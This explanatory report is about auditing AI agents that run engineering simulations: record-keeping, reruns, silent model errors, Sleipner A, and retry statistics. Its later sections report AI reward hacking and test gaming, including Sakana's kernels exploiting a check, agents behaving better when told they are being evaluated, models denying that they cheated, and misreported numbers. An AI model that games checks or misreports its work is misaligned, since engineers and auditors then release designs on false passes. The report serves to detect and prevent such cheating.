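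An outside recorder can also miss runs. The second GKN engineer ran the agent's scripts personally, so a recorder that captured only the agent's tool calls could have missed all eight runs. A firm with a complete archive can still search it badly. In July 2026, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident.

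### Rerunning the agent

Running everything again to check a doubtful record usually fails for the agent, partly because a language model picks its words with some randomness. Most vendors let customers reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the piece of text it ranks highest.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary between runs, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A vendor's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. When two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and everything after that word may differ. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the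 same tasks at temperature zero, and the verdict on whether the answer was right differed in about 15 percent of cases.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade, cites a test in which leading models repeated their decision on identical inputs between 50 and 96 percent of the time. Some small models repeated theirs almost every time but were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time.

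The data and models an agent relies on can also change. If the materials database revises its strength figure for Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C, the same query will then return a different value, and the agent may reasonably act differently. Vendors update the models they host without notice, as Ren and colleagues point out, so a firm may not be running the model it tested. Sometimes a different model answers the prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes how Claude Fable 5 passed some test prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering.

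A model can also become unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the model's documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows that access later returned, but vendors also retire old models permanently. Jet engines fly for decades, so the model used to design a component will probably be gone by the time an investigator wants to query it. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can at least archive a copy.

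The only evidence of what happened in either engineer's session is what somebody recorded at the time. GKN's ten autonomous runs are evidence of how often the agent succeeds at the task, but even a perfect rerun would not show what happened in those sessions.

### Rerunning the simulator

An auditor can usually rerun the logged simulator inputs without the agent. Gurram reran every successful logged call to a stateless tool (one that keeps no memory between calls) in the simulator. All 10,396 results matched, apart from dates that the forecast tool took from the clock. The calendar tool was different because several sessions shared one store of appointments, so the result of a call depended on what the other sessions had just done.

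Rerunning an engineering simulation may not reproduce the output file exactly. A solver that splits its work over many processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits. Output files also often contain the date of the run, which is enough to change the hash. An auditor should therefore compare the stresses within a stated tolerance and treat a hash mismatch as a reason to look further. The firm also has to keep a runnable copy of the exact software version, along with the solver settings and every input file, including any that the main file refers to.

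Part of the agent's work can also be repeated. Anyone with the 85-line program from the GKN session can rerun it on the manufacturer's file and compare the forces, provided the firm also kept the version of the loads package that the program used.

If rerunning the archived software on the archived inputs reproduces the logged stresses, then the stresses follow from those inputs, and it matters less whether the original run took place on the date in the log. If the rerun gives different stresses, the auditor cannot tell from that alone whether someone altered the output, the firm archived the wrong software version, or the solver is unstable.

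### An auditor that cannot change the evidence

Agents produce more records than people can read, so firms will want to use AI to review them. One model could then approve another's unsupported account of a run after reading only that account. Ren and colleagues propose a design meant to prevent this. They rank evidence roughly as a financial auditor would, from weakest to strongest: the agent's own explanations, internal logs, reruns and inspection of the model, and confirmation from outsiders such as a broker. A record that the agent can rewrite ranks with the agent's own explanations, however detailed it is.

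The design has three layers. Ordinary software keeps the records, reruns decisions and compares the trading agent's books with outside records. An AI auditor reads the results, reconstructs the order of events and drafts findings. Each finding must cite the records behind it and state how strong they are. A person then checks the cited records and signs off on the findings. The AI auditor cannot alter the records or the agent, and it uses a different family of models from the agent because two copies of one model may share blind spots.

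In their invented example, a trading agent's books show 3,000 Nvidia shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, because the broker had filled only part of one order. Comparing the two records reveals the gap without anyone having to interpret the agent's reasoning. At an engineering firm, the same software could compare the forces in the report with those in the output files, and the solver runs in the log with those in the scheduler's list.

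This is still a proposal. Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a trading simulation and measuring how many of the affected decisions the auditor finds. They also suggest checking whether the AI layer adds anything to the ordinary software beneath it. The second test seems more important, because much of the benefit could come from matching two lists, which ordinary software can do. Giving the auditor read-only access also doesn't fill any gaps in the log it works from.

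Current practice falls well short of what such an auditor would need. Ren and colleagues looked for trading studies that recorded five things about each decision: time-stamped inputs, the stated reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three.

### What to capture

For an engineering run, each of these claims needs its own material in the record:

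- A particular model wrote this call. Keep the full input and settings, the response as it arrived, the exact model version, and any notice that another model answered instead. Vendors may withhold or summarise the reasoning text, so keep whatever they release.
- The tool ran with these values. Keep the call as the model wrote it and as the harness executed it, along with the exit code, the raw output and a matching entry from the simulator's host or the scheduler.
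- These files went in and those came out. Keep the files themselves, their hashes and the link from each number in the report to the output it came from.
- A named person approved the step. Record the approval through a channel that the agent cannot write to, with the version of the plan or file that the person saw.
- Nobody has changed the record since. Chain the entries or put them in a Merkle tree, and lodge the latest hash with an outsider at short, regular intervals.
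- Nothing is missing. Compare the number of runs in the log with a count from a system that neither the agent nor the harness controls, and include the runs that people started by hand.
- Someone else can repeat the calculation. Archive the software in a form that still runs, with the solver settings, the number of processors and the tolerance for comparing results. Keep all of it for as long as the part is in service, even if the law allows the firm to delete its logs sooner.

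## Does a recorded pass show that the design is right?

Suppose that GKN's record is complete, that nobody has altered it, and that a rerun of the loads tool gives the same six files. Every check in the record has the word "pass" beside it. An engineer who has to release the part still needs to know what that word means, and it could mean any of four things:

1. The model ran. The software accepted the input and the solver finished without an error.
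2. The model matches the specification. It has the geometry, loads, units and rules that somebody asked for.
3. The simulator matches reality. The physical part or plant will behave as the simulation predicts.
4. The specification was the right one. It described the problem the engineers actually had.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Without the 1.04 factor, GKN's analysis would have run to the end on the wrong loads. With the factor, it could still have understated the stress in a corner where the finite elements were too large. Even an accurate stress calculation would not have shown that the design was right if the factor had been out of date. These examples leave out the cases that nobody ran and the checks that an agent got around.

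Whether a model runs is the cheapest of these things to check automatically. A recent experiment measured how much that check is worth.

### Thirty models that ran and were wrong

Factory planners use discrete-event simulation to decide how many machines, workers and storage spaces a plant needs. The program jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, and tracks queues and working time. For *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) built SimuLean, a simulator of this kind for AI agents to operate, then tested whether the agents' models were right.

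They wrote 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to production lines based on published data, and a reference model for each. They set four of the tasks aside while designing the agent's commands, so that they could not tune the commands to those tasks. In each attempt, the agent received a short plain-language description and had 30 minutes and 150 tool calls, with no human help. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the tasks in several set-ups, three times in each, making 243 attempts in total.

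A separate program did the scoring, without using the agent's own report. It compared 100 runs of the model the agent had left behind with 100 runs of the reference model. Throughput and utilisation (the share of time that a machine or worker is busy) had to agree within 5 percent, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15 percent. The whole 90 percent confidence interval for the average difference had to fall inside the margin. For example, a throughput 4 percent above the reference would fail if the interval ran from 2 to 6 percent, because the true difference might be more than 5 percent.

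By this standard, 207 attempts produced valid models. Six ended when they reached the limit on how much text the agent could process. The other 30 were silent errors.

SimuLean's build-and-run gate builds the model, runs it briefly and rejects it if it crashes or gets stuck. The gate was active in 216 of the attempts and rejected none of them.

| Silent error | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Counted an operator's breaks as working time | 15 |
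| Doubled a demand that had already doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that nobody had asked for | 2 |
| Modelled a forklift's work differently from the description | 1 |

The most common error came from a task with two workstations and an operator who takes breaks. The agent stopped the stations for the break but did not stop the operator. If a break began while a part was being processed, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the simulator counted the break as work. The operator therefore appeared busy 94 percent of the time instead of 88. Throughput and queues were correct, so the error would not have affected decisions based only on output, but it might have led a planner to hire another operator needlessly.

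In the nine demand errors, the agent started from an existing model and a note that demand had doubled. The existing model already included the higher demand, but the agent doubled it again. The note's wording was partly responsible, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira classify the error as an ambiguous specification. But the agent made the same mistake in all nine attempts, with both language models, and never asked what the note meant. A firm that repeated the run to check the result would have got the same wrong answer each time and probably trusted it more.

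A wrong model can also lead to a right decision. Two attempts treated minutes as hours, which made their throughput estimates for the line 60 times too low, but they still found the best way to divide storage space between the machines.

### What better checks can find

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira next wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One tests that no parts vanish, and another that nobody is working at a stopped station. A third uses Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is their arrival rate and W is the average time they stay. If ten parts arrive every hour and each stays for half an hour, there should be five in the system on average.

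The eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. Fifteen of the 16 were the operator error, which the check for work at a stopped station caught every time without a false alarm. The other was caught by luck, when a model with the wrong time unit failed the Little's law check because the test run was short. The researchers had already seen the agents' failures when they wrote the checks, so a firm facing unfamiliar errors would probably catch fewer. Of the 200 finished models that passed all eight checks, 14 (7 percent) were wrong, compared with 13 percent of models before the checks.

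They also planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate rejected four, all of them missing connections that stopped a line. The behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference models caught 32. The comparison's score on these planted defects is more informative than its perfect score on the agents' errors, because an attempt counted as a silent error only if it failed the comparison. The 13 defects it missed suggest that some of the 207 "valid" models also contain mistakes that are too small or too far from the measured outputs to show.

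A full record of how the agent built the model did not make the model more likely to be right. In the later version of the set-up, the agents built 105 of 108 models entirely through SimuLean's own commands, so a reviewer could follow every step. On the nine simplest tasks, Opus produced 24 valid models out of 27 with those commands and 25 without them, when it had to write code instead.

A clearer specification may have helped more. On six of the tasks, Opus also wrote models from scratch with SimPy, a programming library for simulation. All 18 SimPy models were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean, where all three failures were due to the operator error. The instructions for SimPy defined a busy operator as one "busy working on a part", which almost ruled out that error.

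### An error in the experts' model

A comparison with a reference model is only as reliable as that model, and experts make mistakes too. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had the agent rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds joints for jackets, the steel frames that hold offshore wind turbines above the sea. Experts had built the original in FlexSim, a commercial simulator, and it gave 4.84 working days per jacket. The target was one jacket per five-day working week, so the design seemed to have a little time to spare.

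The agent built three SimPy models from a written specification, and they gave results between 5.11 and 5.14 days. One model that was 6 percent slower than the original might have contained a mistake, but three were unlikely to contain mistakes of the same size. The researchers checked the original stage by stage and found that one job occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building. With the right crane, the original gave 4.98 days. Nine new models built by the agent came within 0.4 percent of that figure. The workshop met its weekly target in only about half of the simulated runs.

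The agent's first models had followed a specification that contained the same wrong crane. One of the researchers had written that specification from the original model. The researchers also changed two of the specification's rules for moving material to match the original, so the crane may not explain the whole gap.

Before the correction, some of the agent's SimuLean models came closer to the published figure than the SimPy models did. The agent had admitted to simplifying some of the rules in the closest ones. An auditor who judged the models by their agreement with the published figure would have preferred these simplified models.

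Each of the first SimPy runs took about 14 minutes and cost about two dollars, so a firm can easily afford a second model for an important decision. The second model should not come from the same agent and the same text, because it may then double the demand again. A second model also does not establish whether either model matches reality. Nobody compared these models with a working workshop, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira leave that step to the engineer.

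### A model file is not yet the right structure

*StructureClaw* shows how many runs for beams, trusses and building frames fail at each stage between a model file and a correct result. Nine language models attempted 50 written tasks three times each in two settings, producing 1,350 outcomes per setting. In the generic setting, the agent had only general instructions for structural models and for the requested analysis. In the full workflow, it could also choose specialised instructions, for example for steel frames, with more guidance on what to produce and how to check it.

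| Requirement met | Generic setting | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| There is a model file with enough points and members | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| An analysis produced results | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| The structure matches the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| The solver's results match too | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| The run met every requirement of the task | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The check on the model file only counts points and members, so a frame with its supports in the wrong places would pass. The structural match is much stricter because it requires every point, member and load to pair up with one in the reference model, with positions within 5 centimetres, loads within 5 percent and identical supports.

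In the generic setting, 856 outcomes included analysis results, but only 337 had the right structure, so in at least 519 cases a solver produced results for a structure that differed from the reference. The solver itself was rarely the problem, since the results agreed with the reference within 1 percent in 329 of the 337 cases with the right structure.

The 25 percent figure is probably too harsh, because the strict match would reject a beam divided into more pieces than the reference uses, even though an engineer can reasonably do that. The two settings also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the full workflow helped most. Even with the full workflow, only 67 percent of the pairings of task and language model succeeded in all three attempts, so one clean trace is weak evidence that the next run will be clean.

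A finished report is even weaker evidence than a model file, because a language model can write one without any analysis. The benchmark accepts any text of more than 100 characters as a report, and a model can easily fill that with plausible displacements. *StructureClaw* counts the numbers only if the report contains the results of the current analysis, almost digit for digit. The analysis must be current because an agent may change the structure after a real solver run and then quote the results for the old one. Only four of the tasks required a report, so the benchmark shows little about how often reports go wrong.

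### Lights that were still on

The reference results in these tests also came from simulators. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator's results with the behavior of physical smart-home devices, which are very different from jet engines but cheap to test hundreds of times.

They sent the same commands to a simulated home and to real lights, and pointed a camera at the lights. The camera first had to show that it could tell on from off in the room's lighting that day. Otherwise the trial produced no verdict. The simulator passed all 240 trials. The real lights gave four different results, depending on what the researchers checked:

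| What they checked | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The change had registered when the command returned as complete | 240 |
| The software reported the right state after a set delay, often a fraction of a second | 20 |
| The camera saw the right state after the same delay | 42 |
| The light was in the right state once it had settled | 0 |

Every light eventually reached the commanded state, so the simulator's pass was correct about the final result. In 17.5 percent of trials, though, it was wrong about what the camera showed at the chosen moment. At the shortest delays, every failure the camera recorded was a light still on after a command to switch off. Such a delay does no harm in a living room, but an agent that moves straight on to its next step may act on a change that has not happened yet. The problem was worse with a television in the same home. After someone switched it on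 by other means, the software kept reporting the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest trials.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator. It gave the same result as the first in every case that both could assess, and it missed the same kind of failure. Neither simulator represented the delay between a command and its effect, so their agreement gave no extra assurance. A second model helped in the welding workshop because only one model had the error.

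Measurements from the real home were more useful. The researchers used earlier physical trials to forecast failures when a door sensor switched on a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured with real devices. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In 96 trials, assuming a 1 percent risk after every pass scored 0.32, the researchers' forecast scored 0.09, and a simple table of how long each device had taken in the past scored 0.03.

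The 17.5 percent figure describes one home. At two other sites with different equipment, the software waited for the device to confirm a change before reporting it, so its completion reports, reported states and settled results were all correct. The cameras at those sites could not measure delays of less than a second.

### Sleipner A

Nobody can build an offshore platform 240 times to see how it behaves. In 1991 Norwegian Contractors was finishing the concrete base of Sleipner A, a gas platform for the Norwegian state oil company Statoil. The base was 110 metres high and had 24 hollow cells. Small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, filled with seawater as the base went down, so their walls had water on one side and air on the other. On 23 August, during a test in a fjord near Stavanger, one of these walls cracked. The base sank in about 18 minutes and broke up on the way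 down. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS* that all 22 people on board escaped unhurt. In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) put the total loss at about $700 million.

The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements and calculated the forces in each. The analysis ran, but it badly underestimated the shear force in the tricell walls, which tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. Statoil's own investigation found that the calculated shear was only 53 percent of the correct value, or 47 percent too low, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). Later accounts give slightly smaller errors. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an engineering-simulation association, gives 45 percent, and Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), a study based partly on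 internal investigation reports, gives 43. By these figures, the true force was between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated one. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder's inquiry reached the same main conclusion as Statoil's, and full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it.

An engineer could have calculated the right shear force by hand. Water presses evenly on the wall, and the supports at its two ends share the load equally, so the shear at each end is V = pL/2, where p is the pressure and L is the length of the wall. In the simplified geometry that NAFEMS uses, L is 5 metres. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, or roughly 650 kilonewtons per square metre. The shear at each end was therefore about 1,600 kilonewtons per metre of the wall's height, and 53 percent of that would be about 850.

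The finite element method can give the right answer if the engineer reads the right output. NAFEMS shows that the forces at the corners of the elements balance the water pressure, so they give the correct shear even with a few large elements. Engineers often add up the stresses inside the elements instead. With large elements, that method can give the shear the wrong sign. With the smallest elements in the exercise, the answers on the two sides of the cut still differed by about 20 percent of the true value. A recording of such a run could contain both the right force and a wrong one, with no error message.

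The designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. Their formula came from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 and predicted failure under 120 metres of water, as Collins and colleagues report. The wall had to withstand 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, or 105 metres, so it was strong enough according to the formula. A second analysis with smaller elements would have corrected the forces but not the error in the formula. The software was supposed to identify the critical places for engineers to check by hand. Because it underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not identify the ends of the tricell walls, and the engineers had no prompt to check them.

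Wackers describes plenty of quality assurance on the project, including internal checks under a certified system, reviews by Statoil and reports by an outside verifier, Veritec. Veritec had warned that irregular elements, especially long, narrow ones, might make the results inaccurate. The design team consulted two experts about them, corrected some and left those in the tricells alone. The file contained both the warning and the reasons for leaving the tricell elements unchanged. They were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, the software handbook accepted up to 45, and an earlier platform had used similar elements in another part of its structure.

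Wackers concludes from this that the team made no error, since it broke no clear rule and followed good practice as its members understood it. This account rests partly on a report in which the design team defended itself against legal claims. It still usefully corrects the professor who told Wackers that any second-year student would have seen the mistake, since the reviewers missed it. But the team's compliance with the handbook is little evidence that the forces were right. Comparing the shear at the two ends of the wall with the total water load would have exposed the mistake, without a reference model or a second simulator.

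After the sinking, the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, and had built most of it by the time new computer results arrived. Ivar (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, called for commercial software to warn users automatically when an analysis risks such errors. A warning about the forces would have addressed only part of the problem. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, Statoil's investigators concluded that even correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint where the tricell walls met needed its own detailed analysis. The designers had simply given it the same shear reinforcement as the walls.

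## Does the record show what was tried and what was never checked?

At Sleipner A, software meant to pick out the places engineers should check by hand missed the ends of the tricell walls. An AI agent makes similar choices when it decides which cases to simulate, whether to retry after a failure and which results to report. Those choices largely determine how much a pass proves, but someone who reads only the reported passes cannot see them.

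### Choosing 80 cases out of 1,035

Grid planners need to know which breakdowns would overload the rest of the network. In an N-1 study they remove one branch (a line or transformer) at a time from the model, and in an N-2 study they remove two at once. A small grid with 46 branches has 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. A grid with 10,000 branches has almost 50 million, so on a large network somebody has to choose which pairs to simulate.

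*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents make this choice. The test grid had 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and 46 branches that could fail. An agent could run full simulations of 80 pairs of branch failures and then submit the 20 pairs it considered most dangerous. Two screening tools roughly ranked the pairs without using up any of the 80 runs, but only a full simulation counted as evidence. A hidden scoring program simulated all 1,035 pairs and ranked them by how badly they overloaded the remaining branches or split the grid into separate parts.

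Let S be the set of pairs the agent submitted, V the set it simulated and W the 20 worst pairs. Two of the scores are then:

- Evidence rate = |S ∩ V| / |S|, the share of the submitted pairs that the agent had simulated.
- Evidence-backed recall = |S ∩ V ∩ W| / |W|, the share of the 20 worst pairs that the agent had both simulated and submitted.

An agent that simulates and submits 20 harmless pairs has an evidence rate of 1 and a recall of 0. The table averages results over eight versions of the grid, each with different loads and generation.

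| Who or what chose the pairs | Pairs simulated | Evidence rate | Evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading screen (most heavily used branches first) | 80 | 1.000 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 1.000 | 30% |
| Mixture of three screens | 80 | 1.000 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.000 | 8% |
| Random choice | 80 | 1.000 | 8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.000 | 1% |
| Topology (branches at the best-connected buses first) | 80 | 1.000 | 0% |

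GPT-5.5 used its whole budget, never simulated the same pair twice and had a logged run behind every claim. An auditor who traced each claim to its run would have found nothing wrong, yet the agent missed 14 of the 20 worst pairs on average. It could have done better by simulating the top 80 pairs from the loading screen, which was one of the tools it could call. Qwen3.5's scores were identical to those of the other screening tool, which suggests that it simulated the top 80 pairs from the wrong list.

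The language model Command-R failed in the opposite way, by not reporting bad results it had found. It simulated 13 percent of the worst pairs but usually submitted no list, so its evidence-backed recall was only 2 percent. An auditor should therefore also check the trace for results worse than any in the report.

These figures are a poor guide to which language model is best. GPT-5.5's recall had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight versions, so its lead over the mixture of screens is weak evidence that it is better. Mylonas and colleagues say they did not intend a final ranking. They also used a simplified "DC" model, which leaves out voltage limits and reactive power, so a pair of outages that looks harmless in it might still cause a voltage collapse. The gap between methods is smaller for a planner who cares only about the single worst pair. The worst pair GPT-5.5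 found was on average 96 percent as severe as the true worst, compared with 93 percent for random choice.

A firm can calculate the evidence rate from its own records, but not the recall, which depends on the results of the 955 simulations nobody ran. Running a random sample of those simulations would give some idea of what was missed. If 60 sampled pairs all turn out harmless, the firm can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 45 dangerous pairs remain. That would rule out a widespread problem, but there could easily still be 14 dangerous pairs.

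### What a hundred retries do to a pass

Suppose that an unsound design has a 2 percent chance of passing a check by luck. A factory simulator draws random arrivals and breakdowns, for example, so a short run may happen to cover an unusually good day. A pass on a single attempt is then fairly good evidence. But an agent can easily make 100 attempts, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

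1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The chance is above one half after 35 attempts. If the firm keeps only the successful run, its file looks the same as the file for a design that passed on the first attempt.

Rerunning the winner with fresh random numbers takes little computing time and guards against a lucky pass, since an unsound design has only a 2 percent chance of passing again. But a failed rerun has to count as evidence against the design. If the agent instead keeps searching until a design passes twice, each unsound design has a 0.04 percent chance of doing so, and 100 such attempts have about a 4 percent chance of at least one double pass.

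Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent may learn from each failure and improve the design, in which case its final pass deserves more trust than this calculation suggests. But a reviewer needs to see the failed attempts to tell whether the design improved or passed by luck.

How strongly a pass indicates that a design is sound also depends on the share of the agent's proposals that are sound to begin with (the base rate). Suppose the agent makes 10,000 proposals, and the check passes 95 percent of sound designs and 2 percent of unsound ones.

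| | If a tenth are sound | If a hundredth are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound designs that pass | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Unsound designs that pass | 180 of 9,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a design that passed is sound | 84% | 32% |
| Share of all proposals that pass | 11.3% | 2.9% |

The check is equally good in both columns, and each pass looks the same in the log. The firm can tell which column it is in only from the bottom row, and it can work out that row only if it has kept the failures. This is the main reason failed runs belong in the audit record. If p is the share of proposals that pass and b is the base rate, then p = 0.95b + 0.02(1 − b), which gives b = (p − 0.02) / 0.93.

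The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Three passes in 100 runs could reflect a base rate of several percent, or an agent that never proposed a sound design. The firm also has to know how often its check passes good and bad designs. It can measure this by testing the check on known examples of each, as Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira did with their planted defects.

### When the search finds a fault in the check

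If a design passed because of a fault in the check, rerunning the check won't reveal the fault, which will still be there. Long searches tend to find such faults. A design's score is its real quality, which usually has a limit, plus the check's error, which may have none. A search that keeps the highest scores therefore selects for errors in the design's favour as well as for quality.

Suppose that no program for some job can actually run more than three times as fast as the standard one, but each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a timing bug that records a hundredfold gain. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that the top-ranked result is false. After 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of runs, treats such false gains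 as a central way agents fail when they repeatedly rewrite code to improve an automatic score.

The Japanese company Sakana AI ran into this problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do intensive calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. It tested each kernel for correct output and speed, then used the results to look for faster ones. Sakana announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which Lange and colleagues described in the launch report as a "verified" dataset.

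Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster. The exploit let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The evaluation program did produce the recorded figures, and running it again would presumably have produced them again.

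Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of cheating kernels that passed the checks in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. Some had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The paper introduces a stricter benchmark to close the loopholes.

Checking run times against a physical limit might have exposed the most extreme cases earlier. A chip can read only so many bytes per second, so a kernel that seems to finish before it could have read its input has skipped some of the work. Like comparing the shear in Sleipner's walls with the total water load, this check relies on neither the program that produced the result nor the one that scored it.

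Sakana published all the kernels it found, not just the best ones, so later researchers could replace any they rejected. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They did not rerun Sakana's kernels, so they still relied on the speeds Sakana had reported.

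### How often current agents cheat

Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has scored 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

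| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. As Faisal points out, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios, so they may not apply to a firm's own stress analyses.

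The test setting may partly explain some of the low rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous researcher, describes a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. In some other runs, Fable 5.2 claimed to use numbers that differed slightly from those in its code. An auditor could catch this by comparing the report with the file.

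Cheating can account for a large share of recorded passes even when most attempts are honest. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 traces from 22 models working on cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the task honestly 26.1 percent of the time, so 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. The harshest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed by cheating.

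Asking the agent whether it cheated is unlikely to settle the matter. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, caught all of them cheating, and found that most would not admit it when asked.

### Remedies and what they cost

Before the agent starts, a firm can write down what counts as a pass, which cases the agent must cover and how many attempts it may make. A timestamped hash of this plan would prove that nobody changed the limits after seeing the results. A fixed plan would make it harder to adapt, though, and engineers partly learn which cases matter by running some. A plan that allowed no changes could have stopped GKN's agent at the unfamiliar file format. A workable plan would allow amendments, each with a reason and a list of the results already seen.

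The wording of the plan also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. "Passes all automatic checks" is therefore a risky definition of success to give an agent, even if the firm's engineers know it is shorthand.

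Counting every run requires rules about retries. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which covers 41 kinds of power-engineering task, lets an agent retry only after an infrastructure failure, such as a dropped connection. Retrying after a poor answer would make the score the best of several attempts. Each result lists the number of attempts and why the earlier ones failed, and Trashchenkov reports the totals with and without the permitted retries.

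Engineering firms would have more sorting to do, because many failed runs come from typing mistakes or missing files and give no information about the design. Ordinary software should classify these failures where it can, because an agent that sorts its own failures could mislabel an inconvenient result as a software fault.

Failed runs can also do harm if other agents read them. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the shared record labelled it as rejected, and nearly all copied one labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A firm should therefore keep rejected cheats where auditors can read them but working agents cannot. If it hides all failures, however, agents will waste time repeating honest mistakes.

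Held-out checks, which the agent never sees, make it harder to tune a design to the test. A firm can't hide the required strength from whoever designs a part, but it can hold back some of the load cases. Trashchenkov's benchmark generates hidden cases by redrawing the numbers in a public task, using a secret number called a seed. It keeps a new case only if a reference method can solve it. Only the operator knows the resulting cases, although anyone can inspect how they are generated. The benchmark also runs agents in an environment with no access to the scoring code, because written instructions not to read it would offer no protection.

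This secrecy conflicts with open records. A log of a held-out case reveals the answer, so Trashchenkov publishes only the totals. A firm could show the full logs to an auditor and then replace the cases. It would also have to limit how often it uses each case, because every pass or fail result tells the agent a little about the hidden check, and after enough retries the check is effectively no longer hidden.

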